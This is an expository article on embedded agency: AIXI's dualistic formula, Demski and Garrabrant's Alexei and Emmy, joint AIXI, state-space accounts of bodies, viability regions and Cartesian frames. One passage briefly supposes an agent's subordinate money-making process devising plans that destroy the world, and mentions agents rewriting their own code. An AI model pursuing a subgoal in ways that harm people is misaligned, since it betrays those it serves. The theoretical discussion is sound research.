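# Embodied and embedded agents: how a world model relates to the body it runs on

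## What does it mean for an agent to be part of the world it models?

In artificial intelligence, game theory and decision theory, an agent is a system that makes observations and chooses actions. The usual picture has two boxes, one for the agent and one for its environment. Actions go from the agent to the environment, and observations come back. A chess program fits this picture well. It observes its opponent's moves and responds with its own, and nothing that happens on the board can change the method it uses to choose moves.

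Every known agent runs on something physical, such as a brain, a robot or a rack of computers. This physical system is the agent's body, in a broad sense, and it is part of the world the agent acts on. It takes up space, uses power and can break. The two boxes leave the body out, and embedded agency is the problem of describing agents with it included.

A laptop that forecasts its own battery life is part of the world it models. A world state is a complete description of the whole world at one moment, including the charge in the battery and the temperature of the room. The laptop's own state is a small part of the world state. If the laptop's state consisted only of its charge (in whole percents from 0 to 100), whether the screen is on, and whether the processor is busy, it would have 101 × 2 × 2 = 404 possible states. The set of those states is its state space. A real laptop's state space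 is vastly larger, since each bit of memory doubles the number of states.

The laptop's world model is whatever it uses to predict how the world will behave, such as when its owner usually plugs it in. The part that represents the laptop itself, including its battery and power draw, is the self-model. Even a self-model this small has to account for the laptop's own forecasting, whereas a weather forecaster can ignore the forecast's effect on the rain. If the battery holds 50 watt-hours and the laptop draws 10 watts, the battery should last five hours. But if the forecasting program draws one more watt while it runs, the battery will last only about four hours and 33 minutes.

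### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explained the difference with two characters in *Embedded Agents* (2018). Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI agents.

Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He learns by ruling out the games that do not match what he sees. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is not in the game and nothing in the game can alter it.

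Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no controller that would let her act on it from outside and see what happens, as Alexei can. Her decision is itself a fact about the environment, and she makes only one decision at a time, so it is unclear what it means for her to pick the best of several.

This can sound like wordplay until one tries to write down Emmy's reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, used a deliberately easy choice: a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, for an agent that cares only about money. Alexei would feed both options into his function and compare the results. Emmy is part of what she reasons about, so she may know herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. Taking the five then has probability zero. The standard formula for what would follow from an action *A* is

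$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \,\&\, A)}{P(A)}$$

and for the five-dollar bill it gives 0/0. The rejected option has no value at all, not even a low one. Things can go worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs about the consequences of its actions, and given enough search time it takes the five. It finds a proof that taking the ten would yield nothing. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic a false statement implies anything.

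Any agent that exists is embedded, including Alexei. He has a brain, and he shares a room with his console, so a fire in the console could hurt him. A dualistic agent is an agent *as some theory describes it*, standing outside its environment and interacting with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. That description is usually good enough for a person playing a game.

### AIXI, the standard dualistic agent

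Alexei has a mathematical counterpart, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a definition of an ideal learning agent. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, sets it up as a series of cycles, numbered from 1 to *m*. In cycle *k* the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as moving a limb. The environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

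$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that represents one guess about how the environment works. *U* is a universal computer, which can run any program, and it runs *q* with the agent's actions as input. The condition under the last sum restricts it to programs whose output matches the observations and rewards. For past cycles, these are the observations and rewards the agent actually received, so the sum excludes any program that would have produced different ones.

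Each surviving program *q* has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1024, while a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. This is a numerical form of Ockham's razor, in which simpler worlds start out more likely.

The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the last cycle. The terms in front of it alternate between maximising and averaging: AIXI takes each possible action, averages over what the environment might return, assumes that it will then choose the best next action, averages again, and so on until the last cycle. The "arg max" at the far left returns the action that starts the best plan.

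Suppose AIXI gave weight to only two programs, both describing a box with one button. The 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for every press, while the 12-bit program gives it only for every second press. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI expects a reward of 0.8 from its first press. It presses the button, and if the reward arrives, it rules out the 12-bit program permanently.

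The agent's actions enter the formula as inputs to *q*, and no program *q* computes them. They come from the "arg max", which is outside every environment on the list. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* describes the result as an environment with a slot that the agent fits into. A program *q* may contain a detailed computer, even one that looks just like the machine AIXI runs on, but the actions still come from outside *q*. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its actions respond to what it observes, but nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy that picks them.

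A further obstacle is that every hypothesis *q* is something a computer can run, but computers can only approximate AIXI's choices. No *q* could therefore contain a working copy of AIXI, even by accident. Demski and Garrabrant picture the agent as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment.

These problems don't affect AIXI when its world is like a game. Hutter reports that one approximation of AIXI learned Pacman, tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The ghosts in Pacman can end a round, but they can't affect the computer running the agent.

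### Four ways in which an embedded agent differs

Demski and Garrabrant list four features that set Emmy apart. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

The designer of a game fixes the interface, which is the sets of sensor values and actions through which agent and environment affect each other, but nobody does this for the physical world. A laptop's official outputs are its screen, speakers and network connection, but it also warms the desk, and that warmth affects its temperature sensor. The boundary between agent and environment is even less clear when the environment contains a copy of the agent. Suppose two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. A program always scores higher by betraying, whatever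 the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both betray. It is unclear whether the copy's move belongs to the environment or is a second output of the same agent.

Including itself in its world model can change what an agent chooses when it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out that classical game theory treats the copy as separate and recommends betrayal. They define agents whose hypotheses describe whole "universes" that contain both the agent and its environment, so the agent has to predict its own actions as well as its observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, and it cooperates. Whether cooperating is rational is a question that arises only for an agent that is part of its own world model,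 and decision theorists have long disagreed about the answer, which the mathematics does not settle.

Size matters because Alexei's way of learning works only if the true game is on his list of hypotheses. Emmy cannot store an exact description of a world that contains her, let alone one for each way the world might be. If every hypothesis she can hold leaves something out, the true world is not on her list. Realizability is the assumption that the true world is on the list, and many of the guarantees for ideal learners depend on it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the size limit for an agent simulated by its environment. The agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state space, which is finite.

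An embedded agent can also change itself, by accident or on purpose. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* gives an example of each: the agent might drop a rock on its own head, or it might rewrite its own source code. AIXI can do neither. Deliberate changes are harder for Emmy, because she has to judge a proposed change to her reasoning using her current reasoning, and she needs some assurance that the new version will still want what she wants.

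All of this is possible because Emmy has parts. Her memory obeys the same physics as a table, so in principle she can study herself as she would study a table. Learning a world model that includes the learner is called naturalized induction. Her parts can also work against her. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants to save the world sets up a subordinate process to make money for that purpose. The process optimizes only for money, and it may come up with plans that make more of it by destroying the world.

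The four features are hard to separate. An agent can rewrite itself only because it is made of parts, and a world much larger than the agent can contain copies of it, which make its input and output channels hard to define.

The obvious small repair that might turn AIXI into Emmy is to let the programs generate the actions along with the observations, so that the same rules have to explain both. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. People had mostly assumed, without proof, that it fails. Wyeth and Hutter proved that it can fail in about the simplest environment there is, one that echoes each action back. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the echo. With a standard rescaling of its probabilities, however, it learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. The failure also needs a worst-case sequence of actions, and nobody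 knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Open questions like this are typical of the subject. In *Embedded Agency*, an entry on a forum for AI alignment research, Pace and Noosphere89 say that embedded agency is not yet a fully formalized research agenda.

### Embedded and embodied

People mix up "embedded" and "embodied" because the words look alike. An agent is embedded if it is part of the world it models and acts on. It is embodied if its particular body, sensors and actuators shape what it can perceive, do and learn.

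A program that proves theorems in a data centre has no limbs or camera, but it still runs on physical chips. The chips can overheat, a technician can switch them off, and someone can start a second copy of the program in the next room. All four of Emmy's complications apply to it. However, the shape of its hardware has little bearing on its theorems, and the proofs come out the same if the technician moves it to another rack.

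Embedded agency requires only that an agent have some physical form. Embodied cognition, a research programme in psychology, philosophy and robotics, makes the stronger claim that the kind of body matters. One of its themes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, is that an organism's body limits the concepts it can acquire, so creatures with different bodies would understand the same surroundings differently.

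Writers use "embodied" and "embedded" inconsistently. In the philosophy of mind, "embedded cognition" means arranging one's surroundings to reduce mental work. For example, children find a quarter of eight more easily when they can move pie pieces around. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) calls an agent embodied when its sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment's state, which is what Demski and Garrabrant mean by "embedded". It also describes intermediate cases. Most simulated agents have a policy that nothing in the simulated world can change, but a designer can make an agent's eyesight depend on finding some resource in that world. Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded" in its environment, though AIXI is the standard example of an agent whose theory treats it as outside the environment.

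Hutter also imagines putting AIXI into a humanoid robot, with a reward that depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its body parts. The robot's body would shape everything it learned. It could learn that a flat battery is followed by a long run of low rewards, and it could consider a world in which its actions have no effect past a certain point. But it could not consider a world in which a blow to the head changes how it chooses, because in every world it can consider, its choices are made outside that world.

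## Why define a body as a set of possible states?

A theory can describe how a blow to the head changes an agent's choices only if it can represent the head, which dualistic theories often cannot do. The partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, has a set of possible states for the environment but none for the agent. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a forum post, adds a set of possible internal states for the agent.

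Several formal accounts of embedded agents similarly describe the body by the states it can be in, as with the laptop whose charge, screen and processor gave it 404 possible states. This description doesn't include the laptop's materials, such as aluminium or silicon.

No standard text defines a body as a set of possible states. The closest wording is in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, where Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) argue that a body that "persists across multiple states must be a set of programs". By "program" they mean a set of world states, not a list of instructions, so a body in their sense is a set of sets of states. Other writers give an agent a state space without discussing the choice, so the reasons are scattered across work on bacteria, street lights and theoretical computer science.

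### A body outlasts each of its states

When a laptop's charge drops from 80% to 79%, we still call it the same laptop, just as we call someone the same person when their state changes. If the laptop were identical to its state at 80%, the drop would have replaced it with a slightly different one. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which sets out open questions about embodiment, lists an identity that lasts through time as one of the essential features of an embodied system.

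Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica rely on the observation that a set containing only the present world state describes the world correctly only until something changes. A description of anything that lasts must therefore stay true across many world states.

This shows that a body is more than one state, but it might still be only the series of states it actually passes through, rather than a set of *possible* states. Suppose the owner never lets the battery fall below 20% before recycling the laptop. The laptop's history then contains no state with 5% charge, although its designers included a low-battery warning for that case. A description limited to this history leaves out what the warning does.

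The laptop's own forecasts need such states too. It might predict that its battery will reach 5% by midnight unless its owner plugs it in. If the owner then plugs it in, the predicted state never occurs, but the laptop had to represent it to give the warning.

### Memory needs more than one state

A body with only one possible state stays in that state whatever happens around it, so it can't record even whether a door is open. To record that, it needs at least two states, and the door has to affect which one it is in.

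A body that records which of *m* events occurred must be able to finish in a different state for each of them, so *m* cannot exceed the number of states, *n*. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and *b* bits distinguish 2 to the power *b* cases. The most that *n* states can hold is therefore

$$b_{\max} = \log_2 n$$

This is zero for a single state and about 8.66 bits for the 404-state laptop, which is enough for the answers to eight yes-or-no questions (256 combinations) but not nine (512).

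Most bodies fall well short of this ceiling. To record eight answers, the laptop would have to use its battery charge as memory, and the charge drains regardless of what it is supposed to record. States also count for less when the body is rarely in them. If state *i* has probability $p_i$, the average information in the body's state is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which reaches $\log_2 n$ only when all states are equally likely. A two-state switch that is off nine times out of ten carries about 0.47 bits. And a device with a million states that resets to the same one every second remembers nothing from two seconds ago.

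A body can also have some knowledge built into it without having any memory. A coin sorter separates coins by diameter because its holes are different sizes, but it cannot learn the size of a new coin. The number of states limits what a body can learn, while the maker's knowledge may lie entirely in how the body works.

### Sensing and acting

A thermometer whose needle is painted on at 20 degrees doesn't sense the temperature, even when the room is at 20 degrees. A working thermometer would show a different reading in a colder room. Sensing therefore depends partly on states that the body is not in. The same is true of acting, since a heater that can never be off isn't responding to anything when it is on.

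Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues define embodiment by this two-way influence in *On Bots and Bacteria*. A system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some of E's possible states can disturb X's state and some of X's possible states can disturb E's. X must therefore have at least two possible states, or nothing could disturb it.

The main example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds food even though its receptors cannot detect direction. Its flagella, the tails that propel it, can in effect only make it swim smoothly or tumble and set off in a random new direction. Chemical processes inside the cell continually promote tumbling. Contact with a nutrient inhibits them, so the bacterium swims smoothly for longer when conditions are good. The explanation of how it finds food includes the tumbling it would have done in poorer water, so watching it swim smoothly is not enough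 to explain it.

Quick and colleagues used states because a definition in terms of states does not depend on what the system is made of, so it can cover both a bacterium and a piece of software. It also makes embodiment measurable, for instance by how much information can pass between system and environment. They were writing a program called Phenomorph that follows links between web pages the way *E. coli* swims, with keywords in place of nutrients. It reacted to pages in various ways but could not yet seek out information, so it is only weak evidence that the idea applies to software.

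The definition is also broad. Under it, even a rock is embodied, since the sun warms it by day and it warms the air at night. Quick and colleagues accept this, and say that embodiment makes interaction possible without making it interesting. Something needs several possible states to sense and act, but having them doesn't make it an agent.

A harder problem with the phrase "could have been otherwise" is that, in a world with fixed rules, it is unclear in what sense the bacterium could have tumbled. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, raise this problem for worlds such as cellular automata, grids of cells that change by a fixed rule. Because the rule determines everything that happens, there seems to be no room for anything that acts. Their solution is to choose a set of patterns, spread over space and time, that count as all the entities in the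 world, and to define action and perception relative to that set.

On this kind of account, calling a tumble "possible" means that the bacterium tumbles in some of the world states or histories the theorist is comparing. It does not mean that the bacterium could either tumble or not tumble from exactly the same world state. Comparing these alternatives is enough to define a state space, but the theorist has to decide which ones to include.

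### Hardware and the state it is in

A memory chip with ten bits has 1,024 possible states, whatever it stores. Suppose a program takes up six of the bits and leaves four for data. While the program runs, the chip moves among 16 states. Loading a different six-bit program moves it to a different group of 16, and there are 64 such groups. The hardware determines which states are possible, the program limits the chip to 16 of them, and the data determines which of those 16 it is in at any moment.

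In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that two computers identical in every bit must have the same software. He treats software as a configuration of hardware, and uses this to argue against the idea of a software mind. Whether or not that argument succeeds, a state space lets us distinguish a machine from what it is running.

Hardware also limits how an agent can behave. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes a 1995 proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A computing architecture *M* has a set $\Pi_M$ of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that it can run within its limits of time and memory. Russell compares an agent with others that could run on the same machine. AIXI has no such limits, and Orseau and Ring point out that a real agent built to its specification would compute forever without acting.

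The distinction between the hardware and its state can change, though. *A Reference Model for IoT Embodied Agents Controlled by Neural Networks* (Nascimento, Cowan and colleagues, 2021) describes street lights that each contain an agent. A light may have a lighting sensor, a motion sensor, wireless communication, a speaker and a switch for the lamp. The designers configure the agent's body by enabling or disabling these parts, and the neural network that controls the light gets an input for each enabled sensor.

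A simpler street light has only a lamp and a motion sensor. When the sensor is enabled, the light has four possible states, because the lamp can be on or off and the sensor can report motion or no motion. When the sensor is disabled, only the lamp's two states remain. We could treat these as two bodies, one with four states and one with two, or we could count whether the sensor is enabled as part of the light's state and treat the light as one body with six. We therefore have to decide what counts as hardware before the hardware can determine which states are possible.

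### One small world, described in three ways

For example, a world of three cells, each of which is 0 or 1, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, from 000 to 111. If the body is cells 1 and 2 and the environment is cell 3, the body has four possible states. Each body state matches two world states, because cell 3 can be either 0 or 1.

| Body state (cells 1 and 2) | Matching world states (cells 1, 2 and 3) |
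|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 |
| 01 | 010, 011 |
| 10 | 100, 101 |
| 11 | 110, 111 |

The body's states divide the eight world states into four blocks of two. An observer who knows the body's state can tell which block the actual world state is in, but not which of the two it is.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, start with the agent and environment already apart. The agent has a state space *X*, and the environment has a state space *Y*. Between them is the interface, with a set *A* of actions and a set *S* of sensor values. Three functions describe how everything changes:

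$$r: X \to A, \qquad u: X \times S \to X, \qquad e: Y \times A \to Y \times S$$

The readout function *r* gives the agent's action, which depends only on its present state. The environment's function *e* takes that action and returns a new environment state and a sensor value. The update function *u* then gives the agent's next state. Together they form one coupled system whose state space is *X* × *Y*, the set of all pairs of an agent state and an environment state. If the coupled system is in the state (*x*, *y*), its next state is

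$$h(x,y) = (u(x,s),\,y'), \qquad \text{where } (y',s) = e(y,r(x))$$

For example, let *X* contain a thermostat's two states, heater on and heater off, and let *Y* contain the whole-degree room temperatures from 10 to 30. There are 2 × 21 = 42 coupled states. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off, staying within the range. The thermostat turns the heater on when its sensor reads "cold" (below 21 degrees) and off when it reads "warm" (21 or above). From (on, 20), the room warms to 21, the sensor reads "warm", and the new state is (off, 21). The room then cools to 20, the heater turns on, and the cycle repeats.

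The size of *X* also limits which agents the functions can define. An agent with one state takes the same action forever, because *r* depends only on the state. If there are two actions and two sensor values, there are two such agents. If *X* has two states instead, there are 4 ways to choose *r* and 16 ways to choose *u*, which makes 64 agents, although some behave alike. With three states, there are 5,832 agents.

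In the three-cell world, *X* has four members, *Y* has two, and *X* × *Y* has all eight world states. But when *X* is labeled "agent", it may leave out much or all of what an engineer would call the body. Virgo and colleagues allow *Y* to include the agent's position, so moving a robot across the room may change only *Y*. *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) treats the entire body as part of the world, so a movement of the agent's own limb is an effect on the world.

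*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* instead starts with the whole world and marks off a part of it. The world has many locations, each of which holds one of a finite number of symbols. A world state ω says which symbol is at every location. If *F* is a finite set of locations, its substate-space is

$$\Omega|_F = \{\omega|_F : \omega \in \Omega\}$$

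Here Ω is the set of all world states, and $\omega|_F$ is the part of ω inside *F*. In the three-cell world, *F* is cells 1 and 2, and the left-hand column of the table lists the substate-space.

The paper's example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. A three-by-three square of cells has 2^9, or 512, possible substates. An embedded agent in such a world has some locations for its inputs, some for its outputs and some for its internal state, and the world's ordinary rules carry out its computations.

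This version has the advantage that the agent is inside the world from the start, and the theorist can't give it more states than its part of the world can hold. Its weakness is that *F* does not move, so a substate-space describes a place better than something that travels. In the Game of Life, for example, a small pattern called a glider shifts one cell diagonally every four steps and soon leaves any patch of cells drawn around it.

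Bennett's version starts with only a set Φ of states. It assumes nothing about what is inside them, so there is no agent or location at the start. A program is any subset *f* of Φ, and it is true in the states it contains. In the three-cell world, "Cell 1 is 1" is the program {100, 101, 110, 111}. That world has eight states and therefore 2⁸ = 256 programs.

A body is a set chosen from these programs. Bennett calls this set a vocabulary, and he takes it to be finite because every computer anyone can build has finitely many configurations. One of his examples is the set of all programs that concern only one computer. For cells 1 and 2 there are 16 such programs, because a program can include or leave out each of the table's four blocks.

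A smaller vocabulary of four programs would also work: "cell 1 is 0", "cell 1 is 1", "cell 2 is 0" and "cell 2 is 1". Bennett calls a set of programs from the vocabulary a statement if all of them can be true together. "Cell 1 is 1" and "cell 2 is 0" form a statement, but "cell 1 is 0" and "cell 1 is 1" do not. Adding programs to a statement completes it, so "cell 1 is 1" can be completed with either value of cell 2. Each of the four statements that give a value to both cells corresponds to one of the body's four states.

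The three versions differ in whether they distinguish two bodies. Suppose a second body consists of cells 2 and 3. It also has four states, so a theorist who writes down only *X* could use the same set for both bodies. The substate-spaces differ because each substate assigns values to particular cells. Bennett's vocabularies also differ because his programs are sets of world states, and the set in which cell 1 is 1 is not the set in which cell 3 is 1. Bennett and colleagues conclude that no two organisms share a vocabulary, since sharing one would make them the same body.

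Which version to use depends on the problem. The coupled system *X* × *Y* is the easiest to calculate with, but it requires separating the agent from the environment first. A substate-space includes a location. Bennett's vocabulary requires the fewest assumptions and can describe almost anything, so it helps little in deciding which of the many possible vocabularies is a body.

### The states in which a body still exists

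In the table, "the possible states of a body" means the values that a part of the world can take, which divide the world states into blocks. The phrase can also mean the world states in which the body exists or works at all, which form a single region called the viability region.

Suppose the body in the three-cell world is intact only when cell 1 is 1. Its viability region is then

$$V = \{100,\ 101,\ 110,\ 111\}$$

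It is a coincidence that the region has four members and the body has four states. If the world had a fourth cell outside the body, the body would still have four states, but the region would have eight members.

Confusing the two gives wrong answers about memory. An intact body can store one bit, because it has just two states, 10 and 11. Cell 1 is always 1 while the body is intact, so only cell 2 can record anything. The region's four world states might suggest two bits, as might the body's four states, but the first count includes changes in cell 3, which is not part of the body, and the second includes states where cell 1 is 0 and the body is no longer intact.

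In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, Ay and Löhr (2015) define two collections of events in the world, one for an outside observer and one for the agent, which has no access to some aspects of the world. An event here is a set of world states. An observer who can see all three cells can distinguish 256 events, while an agent that could tell only the values of cells 1 and 2 could distinguish 16. These definitions don't determine whether the body is intact, because a broken machine's parts still have states that an observer can read.

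The idea of a viability region goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Virgo and colleagues trace the notion of an organism's viability boundary, beyond which it can't survive, to his work. They represent such limits with a "good set" *G* of coupled states. *G* may restrict only the agent's state, as when an animal must keep its own temperature within a range, or only the environment's, as when a thermostat must keep a room comfortable.

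A system that is in *G* now may not stay there. Virgo and colleagues give a range of 19 to 25 degrees for a good thermostat, which in the example above contains seven temperatures and therefore 14 coupled states. From (on, 25) the room warms to 26, and from (off, 19) it cools to 18, but the other 12 states never lead out of the range. A set is called forward-closed if the system cannot leave it once inside, and these 12 states are the largest forward-closed set within *G*. The difference between being in *G* and being in this smaller set can matter for a living body, since a person who has just swallowed a lethal dose of poison may still have a normal temperature.

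Virgo and colleagues treat *G* as something an observer chooses, not as a physical property of the system. The observer might be an engineer who wants a robot to do a certain job or a biologist with a hypothesis about how an organism evolved. This is easy to accept for a laptop. One owner throws it away when the battery no longer holds a charge, while another keeps it plugged in and uses it for years. The two can disagree about when the laptop stopped working even if they agree about every state it has been in.

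The idea that an observer's preferences define the viability region is harder to accept for an animal, whose death doesn't seem to depend on anyone's purposes. A theorist could define the region as the states that allow the animal's metabolism to continue, which would make the observer's preferences matter less. Virgo and colleagues mention the idea that organisms maintain their own organization, but they set aside its mathematical description as too difficult for their paper.

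### What a set of states leaves out

A set by itself has very little structure. A combination lock with one dial of 101 positions and another of four has 404 states, as many as the laptop. Each position of the lock could be paired with one combination of the laptop's charge, screen and processor, but the lock still would not forecast anything.

The most obvious thing this definition omits is dynamics, the way one state leads to another. *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition* (Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle, 2022) describes the brain, body and environment as coupled transition systems. In a transition system (*X*, *U*, *T*), *X* is the state space, *U* is a set of labels for transitions, such as button presses, and *T* specifies which states can follow which under each label. Two transition systems are isomorphic if their states can be paired off so that all the transitions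 match, which is not possible for the laptop and the lock.

Isomorphism is sometimes too strict. Consider, for example, a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked. When it is locked, it accepts a coin, which unlocks it. When it is unlocked, a person can push through, which locks it again. A second turnstile has two locked states and two unlocked states, and it goes through all four in turn. The turnstiles are not isomorphic, because one has twice as many states, but each can match whatever the other can do, step for step. Weinstein and colleagues use the standard term for such a match, bisimulation.

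The turnstiles work the same way for a passenger, but the four-state turnstile also stores in its memory whether an odd or even number of people have gone through. Two bodies can therefore behave alike without having the same capacity. They can also have the same number of states and behave differently.

The definition also leaves out material. A computer built from mechanical relays could in principle go through the same sequence of states as one built from transistors, while using far more power. Quick and colleagues leave material out deliberately, because in their view it matters only through its effect on how a system and its environment influence each other. That is reasonable as long as the list of states is detailed enough to include those effects. Adding a temperature reading with 100 possible values would raise the laptop's count from 404 states to 40,400, and the longer list would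 distinguish a cool machine from a hot one. The disagreement is about how much detail a body's description needs, and that may depend on whether the aim is to predict a program's output or when the machine will catch fire.

A state space also contains no history. Two new laptops of the same model have the same states and the same dynamics, even if you bought only one of them. Bennett's vocabularies can distinguish them, because the set of world states in which one laptop is at 50% charge differs from the set in which the other is. But the vocabulary then no longer describes what the two have in common, so an engineer who wants to say something about every laptop of that model needs the more abstract state space.

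To describe a particular body, then, a theorist needs a rule that links each world state to a state of the body. For the three-cell world, with *W* as the set of world states, the rule is

$$f: W \to X, \qquad f(c_1,c_2,c_3) = (c_1,c_2)$$

and each row of the table lists the world states to which *f* gives the same value. Predicting what the body will do also takes a transition rule with inputs from the environment, and saying when it has broken takes a viability region. Even then, *f* picks out the same two cells forever. It can't follow a robot from room to room, or a laptop whose owner has replaced first the battery, then the screen and finally the motherboard.

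## Where does the body end, and what keeps it the same body over time?

A laptop comes with a charger and stops working within hours without it, but most people would say that the battery is part of the laptop and the charger isn't. A theorist who describes a body as a set of possible states has to decide first which parts belong to the body, so the description doesn't settle where the body ends.

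Theorists have tried to define the body's boundary using how influence spreads through space, the choices open to an agent, statistical dependence, and an observer's purposes. The boundary also has to remain correct when the owner carries the laptop next door or replaces its screen.

### Influence from neighbouring cells

In one step of the Game of Life, nothing outside a cell can affect it except its eight neighbours. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, by Lewandowski and colleagues, uses this kind of locality to define an agent's edge. Take a region *F* of the grid, with its substate-space of possible patterns. Call the surrounding cells that can affect *F* in the next step *b*(*F*). The patterns that those cells can hold make up the boundary-space of *F*, and they satisfy

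$$T|_F(\omega|_F,\ \omega|_{b(F)}) = T(\omega)|_F$$

Here *T* is the rule that turns the world state ω into the next one. The right-hand side updates the whole world and keeps only what is in *F*. The left-hand side gets the same result using only the patterns inside *F* and on the surrounding cells.

The paper illustrates this with a single cell. Its colour two steps later depends on the next ring of cells too, 24 surrounding cells in all, because its neighbours also change in response to cells further out. For a three-by-three region, the count is 16 cells for one step, 40 for two and 520 for ten. How much of the surroundings matters therefore depends on how far ahead one wants to predict.

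Lewandowski and colleagues call an agent in such a grid an embedded automaton. If its input cells hold *x*, its output cells hold *y* and its internal state is θ, two functions describe what it does:

$$y = \pi(x, \theta), \qquad \theta' = u(x, \theta)$$

The first gives the output and the second gives the next internal state. The world may take several steps to carry out one update of the automaton, so let *k* be that number.

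Their main result about the edge is that if the input cells are exactly the cells that can affect the internal state over *k* steps, the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process for the agent. This follows because only *x* can reach the internal state within those steps, so *x* and θ determine the next θ. The agent observes only *x*, its output *y* serves as its action, and the world's own rule determines what happens next.

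So the two-box picture can be exactly right for an agent that is physically part of its world, if every outside influence on its internal state comes through its inputs. Oddly, the hidden state of the decision process in the proof is the state of the whole world, including the agent's own cells.

A real body is unlikely to meet the condition. A laptop's official inputs include its keyboard and its network connection, but sunlight through a window can also warm the processor and slow it down. An engineer could list heat as another input, but would then have to add knocks, magnetic fields and spilled coffee, until the list included everything that can affect the laptop.

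A more basic weakness is that every region has a boundary-space, including an empty patch of the grid, or the left half of a laptop together with a piece of the desk. A boundary-space describes what can cross an edge once someone has drawn it, but it gives no reason to draw the edge in one place instead of another.

### What the agent can choose

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, draws the line without mentioning places at all. A Cartesian frame consists of a set *A* of ways the agent can be, a set *E* of ways the environment can be, and a function that gives a possible world for each pair:

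$$A \times E \to W$$

In his main example, the weather is either rain or sun, and a person either carries an umbrella or doesn't. That makes four possible worlds. The table below shows the frame for a person who knows the weather before deciding.

| The agent's option | If it rains | If it is sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Carry none | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
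| Carry one only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry one only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The first two rows alone are the frame for a person who decides without knowing the weather. An agent controls a fact if one of its rows guarantees the fact and another rules it out. With only two rows, the person controls whether they carry an umbrella, but not whether the umbrella matches the weather. With all four rows, they control both.

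The table also determines what an agent can observe. An agent can observe whether it is raining if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first in rain and the second in sun. Of the two agents, only the four-row one has all of these combinations.

Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one option. If an agent controlled whether it carried an umbrella and could also observe this fact in this sense, it could adopt the rule "carry an umbrella only if I am not carrying one", and no world satisfies that rule. The result draws a kind of boundary between agent and environment, with the facts the agent controls on one side and the facts it observes on the other.

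But the same four worlds allow many frames. Swapping the rows and columns of the two-row table makes the weather the agent and the person its environment. We could also treat the person and the weather as one agent with four options, which controls everything and observes nothing of interest. Or the agent could be a bystander with a single option, who controls nothing. All of these are proper Cartesian frames, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over the others.

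Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, treat this as an advantage. We can think of a corporation, its sales department, or a personal assistant in that department as an agent, and frames can describe how the options of these agents fit together. Garrabrant and colleagues also treat two acts as the same if they lead to the same world whatever the environment does. If the possible worlds record only umbrellas and weather, carrying the umbrella in the left hand is the same option as carrying it in the right. These become two options if the worlds also record which hand holds it. How much of a body appears in a frame therefore depends on how finely the theorist describes the world.

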